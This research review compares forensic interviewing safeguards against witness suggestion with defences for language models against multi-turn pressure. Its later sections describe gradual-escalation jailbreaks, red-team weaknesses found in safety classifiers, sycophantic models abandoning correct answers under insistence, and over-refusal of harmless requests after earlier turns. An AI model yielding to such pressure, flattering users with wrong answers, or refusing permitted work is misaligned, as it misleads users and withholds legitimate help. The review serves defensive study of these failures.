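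| Only suggestion matters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The model's replies are harder to match in length, because a suggestive question may draw a longer answer. Researchers could run the experiment once with the model's real replies and once with prewritten replies of equal length. The first run would measure the whole effect of the conversation, and the second would remove the part that depends on what the model said.

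For refusals, the user would make the same request ten times in ten separate chats, ten times in one conversation with neutral wording, and ten times in one conversation while criticising each refusal. Suppose at least one attempt succeeds for 40% of requests in the separate chats, 30% in the neutral conversation and 55% in the critical one. Earlier refusals would then seem to make the model less likely to comply, and criticism would more than offset this. Comparing the 55% with a 5% success rate for a single attempt in a separate chat would hide both effects.

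The judge should see each reply and the request it answers, but not the rest of the conversation, and should receive replies from all conditions in random order. People should check a sample from every condition, including replies the judge marked as safe. Researchers would need about 350 independent conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the 5% significance level. The conversations should cover many different requests, because hundreds of runs with the same two or three would give a precise answer only for those requests.

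## How do forensic interviewing protocols prevent contamination, and how well do they work?

A forensic interviewing protocol is a set of instructions for questioning someone whose account may become evidence. Most of the rules concern what the interviewer says. Even when an interviewer follows them perfectly, they can't undo a suggestion that the witness heard before the interview, for example from a relative. Psychologists have therefore also looked for ways to help witnesses resist suggestions, and courts have developed ways to check an interview afterwards.

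| Who has to act | Safeguards | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewer | NICHD protocol, cognitive interview, Méndez Principles | Keep suggestions out of the interview |
| The witness | Ground rules, warnings, early recall, confidence training | Resist suggestions, including those from outside the interview |
| The reviewer of the record | Full recording, independent review, taint hearings | Detect suggestions and limit their effect on the verdict |

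Some safeguards depend on more than one person. For example, the interviewer explains the ground rules, but they help only if the witness uses them.

### An interview under the NICHD protocol

*A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) reports that interviewers in several countries rarely used open questions, even after extensive training, and often believed they were following recommended practice. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) therefore wrote a protocol for interviewing children, with sample wording for each stage.

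The interviewer begins by explaining the ground rules. The child may say "I don't know", "I don't remember" or "I don't understand", and should correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child practices these rules, for example when the interviewer asks her the name of a pet she has never heard of. In Gudjonsson's theory, people are more suggestible when they believe they ought to know the answer. By allowing "I don't know", the interviewer tells the child that she doesn't have to know it.

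Next, the interviewer talks with the child about things she enjoys and asks her to describe a recent, neutral event in detail, such as a birthday party. Children are used to adults who ask short questions and already know the answers, so describing a neutral event first teaches the child that this adult wants a full account in her own words.

To introduce the subject of the investigation, the interviewer starts with a very general prompt, such as asking why the child has come to talk, and becomes more specific only if the child doesn't bring it up. If the child makes an allegation, the interviewer asks her to tell everything that happened, lets her finish, and bases later questions on what she has said. The table lists the kinds of question in the order the interviewer should use them, with examples from a staged play session in *Beyond Field Studies* (Pérez-Cano, Prieto Redín and colleagues,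 2026).

| Kind of question | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | First, and throughout |
| Cued invitation | "You said you were drawing, tell me more about that." | To expand on the child's own words |
| Directive question | "What color was the pencil?", if the child has mentioned a pencil | After invitations no longer produce details |
| Option-posing question | "Did he give you the pencil?" | Late, and only for essential missing details |
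| Suggestive question | "What color was the pencil?", if the child has not mentioned a pencil | Never |

The same question about the pencil can be directive or suggestive, depending on what the child has already said. Interviewers therefore have to remember everything the child has said, and later reviewers need a complete record of the interview.

To answer an invitation, the child has to search her own memory, but she can answer a yes/no question by just accepting or rejecting something the interviewer thought of. After a focused question, the interviewer should return to an invitation, so that a child who has only said "yes" goes on to give an account in her own words. The interview ends with a neutral topic.

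Interviewers should also be supportive, regardless of what the child says. In the McMartin experiments, praise that depended on the child's answers increased false accusations. However, *Effects of Interviewer Support on Children's Memory and Suggestibility* (2019), a review of 15 experiments, concludes that support makes children more accurate when it doesn't depend on their answers. According to *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases*, a revised version of the NICHD protocol encourages such support throughout and moves rapport-building ahead of the ground rules. The revision responds to the problem of nondisclosure. Lamb and colleagues report that more than a third of suspected victims don't disclose abuse in formal interviews, even when there is clear evidence that it happened.

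### Evidence for the protocol

Lamb and colleagues report that in field studies in four countries, interviewers gave at least three times as many open-ended prompts when they used the protocol as when they didn't, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive prompts. About a quarter of the details still came from these last two types.

These improvements depend on continued supervision. Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (*The Effects of Intensive Training and Ongoing Supervision*, 2002) trained 21 experienced interviewers in one of four ways and compared 96 of their later interviews with 96 similar earlier ones. The interviews clearly improved only when interviewers used the full protocol and kept attending regular training sessions. In a related study, interviewers used fewer open prompts in the six months after supervision and feedback ended.

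Better questions should lead to more accurate answers, but researchers can seldom check this in real cases because nobody knows exactly what happened. In *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol* (Brown, Lamb and colleagues, 2013), 128 children aged five to seven took part in a staged event and answered questions about it four to six weeks later. They were highly accurate overall, but made more errors on directive and yes/no questions than on invitations. Because all the children had NICHD interviews, the experiment couldn't show whether the protocol works better than another method.

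Pérez-Cano and colleagues made that comparison with 123 children, who each played three games with an adult and described the session about two weeks later. Half the interviewers followed the NICHD protocol and half followed British guidelines from 1992, which also favour open questions but give less detailed instructions. The table adds up the average number of details children gave in answer to each kind of question.

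| Children and interview | Correct details | Incorrect details | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (6–7), British guidelines | 22.8 | 1.8 | 93% |
| Younger (6–7), NICHD | 40.8 | 2.6 | 94% |
| Older (11–12), British guidelines | 32.6 | 1.2 | 97% |
| Older (11–12), NICHD | 62.3 | 1.8 | 97% |

The NICHD interviews produced nearly twice as many correct details at about the same accuracy, mainly because the interviewers used more invitations. But neither group of interviewers asked any suggestive questions, so the experiment shows little about how well the protocol prevents contamination. Option-posing questions made up about 30% of the questions in the NICHD interviews and 44% in the others, although the trainers had told interviewers to avoid them.

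To see whether the NICHD protocol affected case outcomes, Pipe and colleagues compared 551 child abuse cases in Salt Lake County, Utah, from before 11 detectives learned it with 729 from afterwards. CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a US government profile, reports that prosecutors filed charges in 40.7% of the earlier cases and 52.0% of the later ones. The National Institute of Justice's *Toward a Better Way to Interview Child Victims of Sexual Abuse* (2011) gives 45% and just over 54% for the same study. Of the few cases that went to trial, 7 of 13 ended in conviction before the training and 16 of 17 afterwards.

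These results suggest that the interviews gave prosecutors stronger evidence. They don't show that the evidence was more accurate, since a false but detailed account could also persuade a jury. Other changes between 1994 and 2000 might have affected the outcomes.

Many interviewers still fall short of the recommendations. Johnson, Grung and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations*, studied a national sample of interviews with children aged two to six. The interviewers typically gave one invitation before switching to other prompts, mostly directive, option-posing and suggestive questions. Yet 83% of cued invitations produced relevant information, so the interviewers didn't switch because the children had nothing to say.

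### The cognitive interview

Psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s, originally for adult witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene, including her surroundings and how she felt, and to report everything, however trivial it seems. The interviewer may then ask her to describe the events in a different order or from the viewpoint of someone else who was there. In the later "enhanced" version, the interviewer also builds rapport, avoids interrupting and fits the questions to whatever the witness is describing.

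These techniques give the witness more cues to her memory without supplying any details of the event. Asking her to imagine the event from another person's viewpoint is riskier, because she could later mistake what she imagined for something she saw. Shortened versions of the interview often leave this step out.

According to Simply Psychology's *Cognitive Interview Technique*, people in an early test gave an average of 57.5 correct statements in an enhanced cognitive interview, compared with 39.6 in a standard interview. In Miami, robbery detectives trained in the method obtained 46% more statements from real witnesses.

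Köhnken, Milne and colleagues (1999) combined 42 studies of the cognitive interview, with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with other interviews, it increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect details by 0.28. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average person in a cognitive interview gives more correct details than about 81% of people in the comparison interviews, and more incorrect details than about 61%. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) reviewed 25 years of research, including 65 experiments, and also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

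An interview method can produce more errors without lowering accuracy, the share of reported details that are correct. Suppose a standard interview produces 40 correct details and 8 wrong ones, and a cognitive interview produces 58 and 11. Accuracy is 83% in the first and 84% in the second, even though the cognitive interview produced three more wrong details. Detectives who can check each detail will probably accept those errors to get 18 more correct details, but a jury that can't check them may be misled if one of the three describes the suspect.

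Most of this research measures how much people remember rather than how well they resist suggestion. The cognitive interview gives the interviewer fewer opportunities to suggest details, but a witness who searches her memory more thoroughly may also recall details she picked up after the event.

### The Méndez Principles

Suspects can face much stronger pressure than most witnesses, as the long interrogations in Iceland showed. In 2021, an international group of experts published the Méndez Principles, which set standards for questioning suspects as well as witnesses and victims. They are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture.

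Under the Principles, the purpose of an interview is to obtain accurate information rather than a confession. Interviewers prepare by studying the evidence and considering explanations other than the suspect's guilt. They inform the suspect of the rights to remain silent and to have a lawyer, build rapport, ask open questions and let the suspect give a full account before probing it. The Principles reject coercion and psychological manipulation, and call for recording, specialist training, extra protection for vulnerable people and independent oversight.

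Unlike the NICHD protocol, the Principles are not a script, so researchers cannot test them as a single fixed procedure. The best evidence for their general approach is a 2014 meta-analysis by Christian Meissner and colleagues, which found that questioning designed to gather information led to fewer false confessions in laboratory experiments than accusatory questioning. Participants typically risked far less than a prison sentence, so the size of the difference may not carry over to police interviews. The Principles are not a treaty, and they bind interviewers only where governments or police forces adopt them.

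### Warning witnesses about misinformation

A witness may have talked to other witnesses or read news reports before anyone interviews her. An interviewer can't remove what she has learned, but can warn her that some of it may be wrong.

Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies of warnings given after the misinformation. According to Higham et al. (2017), these warnings reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size on average. The effect disappeared in some experiments but remained strong in others.

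In most experiments, participants have good reason to trust the false account, because the experimenter supplied it. Blank and Launay suggest that a warning corrects participants' understanding of the task, so they search their memory of the event more carefully. This fits Polczyk's finding that some people gave the false answer despite noticing the contradiction. Experiments may overstate how well warnings work in practice, because an experimenter knows that the account contains errors and a police officer usually doesn't.

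A warning may also work if people hear it before the misinformation. In *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (Karanian, Thomas and Race, 2024), 43 people watched 22 minutes of a silent film about a jewellery burglary, took a memory test and then heard a summary with some false details. Before hearing the summary, about half learned that nobody had been able to verify it. On questions about the altered details, the warned group answered 59% correctly and the unwarned group 37%. The two groups did about equally well on the other questions.

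When the warned participants heard a false detail, brain scans showed more activity in a frontal region that researchers associate with remembering where information came from. They may have been noting that the detail came from the summary, which would make it easier to reject later. But the groups were small, and brain activity is only indirect evidence of what people were thinking.

*Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) reports that related instructions also made witnesses' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants who received them were less overconfident when they felt most certain, which is useful because juries tend to believe confident witnesses.

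Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, found a much weaker benefit when people had to remember one of several similar events. They showed 298 people four videos of surveillance missions, followed by another person's partly false account of the first mission. Half of the participants then read a warning that such reports can contain mistakes and were told to rely on their own memory.

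The warning reduced false answers only on the multiple-choice test, and only when the false detail was entirely new. The average number of these answers then fell from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two. When the false detail came from one of the other missions, the warning made no significant difference, probably because participants really had seen the detail and had to work out when they had seen it. The warning did not increase correct answers on any test. In free recall, few people mentioned the false details even without a warning, so it had few errors to prevent.

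This is an important limit because repeated events are common in cases of domestic abuse and bullying. A stronger or more specific warning might have worked better, but too much suspicion also causes errors. In some experiments, warned participants rejected true details because those details had also appeared in the doubtful account. Researchers call this the "tainted truth" effect.

### Why early recall is a mixed safeguard

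Interviewing a witness soon after an event seems a sensible precaution because recalling details usually strengthens memory of them, and an early interview records her account before other people can influence it. In a 2012 study, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues found that people who wrote a guided account soon after an event better resisted misinformation later.

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009) found that early questioning can instead make people more suggestible. Participants watched an episode of a television thriller, then half answered questions about it while the rest played a computer game. Everyone then heard a summary with some false details and took a final test. Those who had answered questions before the summary reported more of the false details, an effect now called "retrieval-enhanced suggestibility".

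Chan and colleagues proposed two causes. The first test may have shown people which details were important, so they paid more attention when the summary mentioned those details. Recalling a detail may also have left the memory of it temporarily easier to disrupt. Chan and colleagues tested early recall with specific questions, while Gabbert's participants gave a full account. This difference could help explain the conflicting findings, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

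A warning can reduce the danger. In the experiment by Karanian and colleagues, it helped even though everyone had taken a memory test before hearing the false details. Timing may matter, however. In other experiments on retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, a warning worked when it came soon after the misinformation, but not when both the warning and the final test came a day later.

Otgaar et al. point out that conversations about an experience often continue after a well-conducted interview with a child. An interviewer might therefore explain to the parents why they shouldn't question their child. Even if later conversations change the child's memory, a recording of the early interview preserves the earlier account.

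### Raising witnesses' confidence

If some witnesses give in because they doubt their own memory, making them more confident should help. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2019), in *Inducing resistance to the misinformation effect by means of reinforced self-affirmation*, tested this idea with a two-part technique. Participants first wrote down their greatest achievements. They then memorized a list of words, and the experimenters told them they had done better than average. The experimenters had set this average well below the real one, so most people appeared to have an excellent memory.

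In the first experiment, 226 pupils aged 15 to 18 watched a film of a burglary, and some read a summary with six false details. Misled pupils gave an average of 3.17 false answers out of six without training and 1.88 with it. In the second experiment, with 436 mostly older participants, the averages were 2.15 and 1.37. Telling people they were independent thinkers had a similar effect.

The training can't restore a detail that a witness never noticed or has forgotten. In earlier work by Szpitalak and Polczyk, it helped only people who were aware that the film and the summary disagreed. The training also raises an ethical problem, because police can't reasonably lie to witnesses about how good their memory is. Szpitalak and Polczyk say it is unsuitable for real cases in its present form. They didn't measure whether it made people more confident in their false memories, which could make a mistaken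 witness more convincing in court.

### Recording, independent review and taint hearings

To judge whether an interview was suggestive, a reviewer needs to know what the interviewer asked. Notes are a poor substitute for a recording because interviewers tend to leave many of their own questions out of them. Recording has to start with the first interview. By the third or fourth, a child may give a fluent account without prompting, and a recording of that interview alone would not show how earlier questions had shaped the account.

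The camera's position can matter too. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Lassiter and colleagues, people tended to judge a confession more voluntary when the camera focused on the suspect than when it showed the suspect and the interrogator equally. A complete recording can therefore still mislead viewers about how much pressure the interrogator applied.

An independent reviewer can classify each question in the transcript using the NICHD protocol's categories. In the study by Pérez-Cano and colleagues, two trained assistants who worked separately agreed closely on how many questions of each kind an interview contained. Lamb and colleagues report that interviewers in Israel must meet regularly to review one another's interviews. Such reviews help with future interviews, but they can't repair one that has already influenced a child. Reviewers also see only what was recorded, and may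 never learn what a parent or therapist said beforehand.

Courts can exclude testimony that suggestion has made unreliable. The leading American case is *State v. Michaels*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1994. In 1988, a jury convicted Kelly Michaels, a nursery school teacher, of 115 offences against 20 children, and a judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison. An appeals court overturned the convictions in 1993. The state Supreme Court agreed, finding that interviewers had asked leading questions, pressed children who denied abuse and told some of them what others had said. Investigators had not recorded about half of the earliest interviews.

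The court ruled that prosecutors could retry Michaels only after a pretrial "taint hearing". There, the defence first presents some evidence that the interviews were suggestive or coercive. The prosecution must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the children's accounts are reliable enough to use despite those interviews. If it fails, the jury does not hear the testimony. Prosecutors dropped the case later that year.

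A taint hearing gives interviewers a reason to follow good practice, because the prosecution can lose its main witness if an interview was badly conducted. But excluding testimony can also prevent a child who was really abused from testifying. Courts in several other states have declined to require these hearings and let the jury decide how much the questioning affected the child's account. Jurors can do this only if they have a record of the questions and understand how suggestion works.

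## Which of these safeguards transfer to language models?

Forensic protocols mostly restrain the interviewer. They can work because interviewers have supervisors and a court may exclude testimony from a bad interview. A person trying to get past a model's refusal has no reason to follow such rules, so only safeguards that act on the model or on the record of the conversation can help. Rules for questioning are still useful to people who want a sound answer, such as a user checking a fact or an auditor assessing a model before release.

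The table pairs each safeguard for witnesses with its closest counterpart for a model. "Tested" means researchers have measured the counterpart's effect on models, even if the effect was small.

| For a witness | For a model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about misinformation | Instruction to resist or ignore pressure | Tested on factual questions and sycophancy |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | The same permission in the prompt | Plausible but untested |
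| Confidence training | Training on conversations that include pressure | Tested |
| No counterpart | Damping one direction of internal activity | Tested on yes/no answers, untested on refusals |
| Early recall, picturing the scene again | No counterpart if the source is in the context | Inapplicable |
| Independent review of the recording | Classifier that reads the whole conversation | Tested |
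| Taint hearing | Second judgment in a fresh context | Tested on factual answers, plausible for multi-turn refusals |
| Open questions | Open questions, one per context, in varied order | Tested in part |
| Full recording | Published transcripts and settings | Plausible but untested |

Early recall and the cognitive interview help a witness keep or search a fading memory, so they offer little protection to a model, whose context doesn't fade. Having the model answer early doesn't protect it much either, since most models in Wu's experiment gave up their choice when the user objected, even though it was still in the transcript.

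### Warnings

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether a model recovers when someone tells it to disregard earlier pressure. Seven small open models answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two public tests, one about common misconceptions and one with harder questions from many subjects. In each conversation, a scripted user argued for the same wrong answer with growing insistence. Shnaidman then applied a remedy and measured what remained of the effect as

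Δ = p(w | after the remedy) − p(w | no pressure),

where w is the wrong answer the user had argued for.

Shnaidman reports the probability of w at each stage for four of the models. Averaged over both tests, it was 10% without pressure, 92% under pressure and 43% after the user asked the model to ignore the pressure, so the request removed about 60% of the effect. Warnings to witnesses work about as well, cutting the misinformation effect to less than half on average. The effect of the request varied widely. Afterward, the probability was 11% for Qwen2.5-7B on the questions about misconceptions (10% without pressure), but it was still 75% for Mistral-7B on the harder questions (9% without pressure).

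Shnaidman also counted how often each remedy completely restored a model's behaviour across 14 combinations of model and test. The standard was strict. For example, accuracy had to return to within one percentage point of its original level.

| Remedy | Combinations restored (of 14) |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the pressure | 2 |
| The user admits having been wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about the pressure | 2 |
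| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The application removes the conversation | 14 |

By this standard, a warning fails even if it removes most of the effect. In the first four rows, warnings rarely removed the effect entirely, and a warning in the system message, where developers put their instructions, worked no better than one from the user.

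Shnaidman's controls come close to the fair test that research on refusals still lacks. Neutral conversations had almost no effect. Across all 14 combinations, pressure raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 30 percentage points even after the request to ignore it, whereas conversations that only contained the false answer raised it by 5 to 17 points. So neither the length of the conversation nor the mention of the false answer explains the whole effect. The controls don't separate the effect of the user's insistence from that of the model's own replies, because both stayed in the context.

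Reliable evidence helped much more than a warning. When Shnaidman left the pressure in place but added a block of trusted information, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. The information came from the tests' own answer keys, so this shows that the models could use a good source despite the pressure, but not that a real system could find one.

A warning can also come before the pressure. *FIGS* tested a system prompt that tells the model to hold its position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions while acknowledging what the user discloses. With this prompt, GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 27.4% to 8.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 24.9%. The rate fell by about half in the two other models.

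A stricter prompt requiring a neutral, factual tone lowered the rates by a further 5 to 18 points. But the models failed to give users appropriate support in 8–42% of cases, compared with at most 2 cases in 110 under the milder prompt. Warned witnesses can similarly reject true details because they came from a doubtful account. In both cases, the warning has to specify what to distrust, or witnesses and models overcorrect.

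### Permission to say "I don't know"

Interviewers using the NICHD protocol tell a child that she doesn't have to know the answer. Questionnaires for models sometimes press for an answer instead. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) includes instructions that ask the model for its best estimate even when it is uncertain, tell it that a hedged answer is far more useful than a refusal, and allow only a single number as the reply. This is practical because a survey full of refusals yields little data. But if Gudjonsson's theory also holds for models, this pressure to answer should make them easier to mislead.

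The closest evidence comes from Neergaard and colleagues, who let models answer "I don't know". One model used this option less often as the misleading conversation continued. The study did not test models without the option, so that model might have done even worse without it. A direct test would run the same suggestive conversation with and without the option, then count the false details the model accepts and the questions it needlessly declines to answer.

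Children also practise the rule before the interview. For a model, the application could insert a few questions that the text doesn't answer, each followed by "I don't know". Models tend to continue patterns in their context, so this might work better than permission alone, but it could also make a model say "I don't know" when the text contains the answer.

The rule doesn't apply to refusals, because a model that declines a dangerous request isn't uncertain about a fact, and the person asking wants what the model is withholding.

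### Training a model to hold its position

Szpitalak and Polczyk made witnesses more resistant to suggestion by telling them, falsely, that their memories were excellent. Developers can get a similar effect in a model without deceiving it, by changing its weights. The change then applies in every conversation, whereas an interviewer has to prepare each witness separately.

Tran describes earlier work in which training on simple artificial examples made models agree less often with users' opinions. Xie and colleagues proposed a training method to stop models from abandoning correct answers. Such training can make a model too resistant to changing its answers, so researchers should also test whether it still responds to good evidence.

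To improve refusals, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about where a conversation is heading. The training data included 4,000 conversations in which someone tried to get harmful help, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones about sensitive subjects. The model was rewarded for resisting the first kind and for being helpful in the others. The average success rate across seven sets of multi-turn attacks was 74.9% against the original model, 31.4% with the best rival defence and 14.5% with the new training. On tests of excessive refusal, the trained model complied with 93.3% of requests, so it still declined about one in 15.

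An unrelated method with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), trains a model on single requests and replies, then tests it against multi-turn attacks. *TRACE* notes that a conversation can be unsafe even when the model behaves safely at each turn, and that safety training often reduces a model's general ability and makes it refuse harmless requests. Miah and colleagues' data mix addresses the refusal problem directly, since its 600 conversations on sensitive subjects taught the model what it should not refuse.

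### Damping an internal direction

Armstrong found that one direction in a model's internal activity carries most of the pull of an earlier Yes or No. To damp it, Armstrong replaced the activity along that direction with a constant:

h ← h − (h·u − m)u.

Here h is the model's activity at one position in the text, u is the direction, and m is the average amount of that direction in ordinary text. After this change, an earlier Yes leaves nearly the same trace as an earlier No.

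When Armstrong applied the change everywhere, it damaged some models badly. Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose to about 15 times its normal level. The damage came mostly from changing the first token, which receives much of the attention in many models whatever it contains. When Armstrong left that token alone, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. At most 14% of the self-commitment remained, and scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

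The safeguard had larger side effects on yes/no answers. Sixteen models gave the same answer with and without it on at least 90% of questions asked in isolation, but the other three did so on only 78%, 66% and 60%. For those three, the safeguard would change more answers than many users would accept.

Armstrong didn't test the method on refusals and advises against deploying it without testing it on the task in question. An earlier refusal is also an earlier answer, so if damping weakened its influence, a model might become easier to persuade on a second request. Damping might also do little against gradual escalation, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that self-commitment isn't the main reason escalation works.

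### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

A reviewer examines a police interview after it ends, but a classifier can review a conversation as it happens and stop a reply before the user has read all of it. This makes the classifier useful against hostile users, who have no control over it.

Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind judged requests and replies separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one that reads each reply together with the preceding conversation, because a reply can look harmless without the request it answers. The classifier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

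Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. That is about half the rate, but if both systems were equally strong, the new one would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The new system also cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a simpler first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses the model's internal activity, so it needs very little extra computation. This version uses 40 times less computation than the single classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single strategy that drew answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the testing programme did find such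 strategies for an intermediate version, with considerable effort.

The final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first system. These figures measure how often the classifiers would interfere, not how many of the flagged exchanges were harmless. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first system also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

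General-purpose models can do this job too. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes a judge that identifies the intent behind a request and checks the whole conversation for signs of manipulation. Its rules classify a plain question about how phishing works as suspicious, although many people would ask it out of curiosity.

Judging a request by its history creates another kind of false alarm, in which earlier turns contaminate the model's judgment and it refuses harmless requests. *The Violation State* (2026) describes chats in which ChatGPT blocked harmless requests, such as one for a modern kitchen, after an earlier request in the same chat had broken the rules. In 13 of 30 such chats, ChatGPT attributed the block to the earlier conversation, and four times it suggested starting a new chat. Its explanations are weak evidence of the cause, but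 the blocked requests were plainly harmless.

### Detectors of a conversation's course

Some detectors look for a pattern in how a conversation develops. Researchers usually rate them by the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. That chance is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that measures how strongly a user's messages push a model's parameters in a direction typical of harmful requests. The detector scored 0.98 on 537 human-written attacks and a set of artificial harmless chats, but only 0.76 when 2,000 real conversations replaced the artificial chats. The threshold that had flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones, which would make the detector unusable.

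This detector performed worse when given more of the conversation. It scored 0.81 when it rated each message separately and took the highest result, but 0.74 when it processed all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from harmful ones. On successful gradual escalations, the detector did no better than chance with single messages and scored 0.31 with groups of three, so it usually rated the harmless conversations as more suspicious. A second model gave near-random results throughout. The detector's input excluded the model's replies, where the harm in an escalating conversation tends to appear.

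Even the detector's best result would mean many false alarms. It caught 51% of the attacks written by people at a setting that flags 10% of harmless conversations. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were attacks, it would catch 51 and flag 9,990 harmless conversations, so about one flag in 200 would be right.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, represented each message as a point in space and studied the path each conversation traced through these points. They generated 7,525 gradual escalations and tried to predict which would succeed. Their predictions scored 0.99, but almost all of that came from differences in conversation length. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones always ran to the limit of eight. The score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when they compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long. It was 0.61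 when they used only the first two turns.

An early signal leaves time to act, but this one is weak. About 30% of the attacks that the detector flagged went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in the test. Because the data contained only attacks, the results show how well the detector tells successful attacks from failed ones, but not how many ordinary users it would flag.

### Judging the request again in a fresh context

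In a taint hearing, a judge can keep a child's testimony from the jury but can't recover the account the child would have given without the suggestive interview. An application can delete a suggestive conversation and ask the model again, which is the largest advantage that anyone protecting a model has over a police interviewer.

Deleting the conversation restored all 14 of Shnaidman's combinations, but this result was nearly guaranteed because the comparison was also a conversation without pressure. The neutral summary succeeded in 11 cases and the reconstruction of the facts in 12. These two methods are more realistic, because most users want to keep something from their conversation.

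Removing only some of the user's pressure helped much less. Shnaidman tested this by removing the pressure step by step from the five combinations with the largest lasting effects. With the whole conversation in place, the wrong answer's probability was 46 percentage points too high. Removing the most insistent message reduced the excess to 41 points, and removing the two most insistent messages reduced it to 28. The probability returned to normal only when no pressure remained.

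Another option is to remove only the model's earlier replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) considers tasks that a user explains gradually, and writes the problem as

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U),

where U is everything the user has written and A is the model's earlier replies. On average, the replies make a correct answer less likely because they contain early misunderstandings, and leaving them out recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that earlier replies cause problems of this kind in about 14% of turns in a sample of 150 real conversations. A language model made the classifications and people checked some of the cases it flagged, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

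If the model's earlier replies are removed, it can't handle requests that depend on them, such as a request to shorten its second suggestion. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) therefore proposes an interface that lets users correct or delete earlier turns themselves. This helps an honest user who notices a mistake, but it doesn't protect against a hostile user, who would also control what the model sees.

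For refusals, the application has to make the second judgment without the user's help. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes one way to do this. The model first drafts a reply. A language model then reads the draft, infers what request it would answer, and puts that request to the original model in a fresh context. The user gets a refusal if the model refuses the inferred request, and the original reply otherwise.

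This method fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that, in gradual escalation, the model's internal activity represented the same final reply as more harmful when less of the conversation came before it. The method also leaves out the user's framing, because it infers the request from the reply alone. It requires at least two more model calls for each reply that isn't already a refusal.

A fresh context can fail, for example when the restated question carries over the contamination. If someone restates Madiraju's question about the Normans as "How many people lived in their 12 settlements?", the new context still contains the invented number. Whoever writes the restatement, whether a person or a model, should work from the original source and leave out anything that came only from the conversation.

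Harm may also come from a sequence of replies that are each acceptable but together amount to something the model should not provide. A judge that sees only the last request would approve it, so detecting this harm requires reviewing the whole conversation.

In other cases, the conversation history contains a good reason to answer differently. A fresh context would remove earlier signs that a user is in danger, which OpenAI has trained its models to consider, and an honest user's explanation of why she needs to know how a fraud works. A fresh context also doesn't help when the error is in the weights, as with the wrong answers that persisted in a fresh chat in Tran's experiment.

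A judgment made in a fresh context misses harmful sequences, and the history can bias a judgment of the full conversation, so a careful application would use both and refuse if either flags harm. Suppose a classifier of the whole conversation catches 80% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, while the fresh-context judgment catches 60% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 92% (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) and flag about 3%. In practice their errors would probably overlap, which would lower both figures.

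### Rules for people who want a sound answer

An honest questioner can avoid suggestion by asking open questions, and loses nothing by doing so. "What does the passage say about settlements?" presupposes less than a question that mentions 12 settlements. This rule transfers to language models more safely than the others because it doesn't depend on why suggestion works. The questioner should also avoid revealing a preferred answer and should respond to every answer in the same neutral way, as a good interviewer does with a child.

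Asking each question in a new conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, as long as the service doesn't draw on memory from other chats. No protocol for witnesses can prevent that influence completely. An evaluator with 20 questions who wants 30 answers to each needs 600 separate conversations, which are easy to script but tedious to run by hand. This only works for questions that make sense on their own.

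When questions have to share a conversation, the evaluator can vary their order. With 20 questions, 20 orders are enough for each question to appear once in every position. This reveals the influence of earlier answers but doesn't remove it. If a model answers Yes 80% of the time when a question comes first and 50% when it comes last, reporting only the 65% average would hide the most important finding, which is that the answer depends on the question's position.

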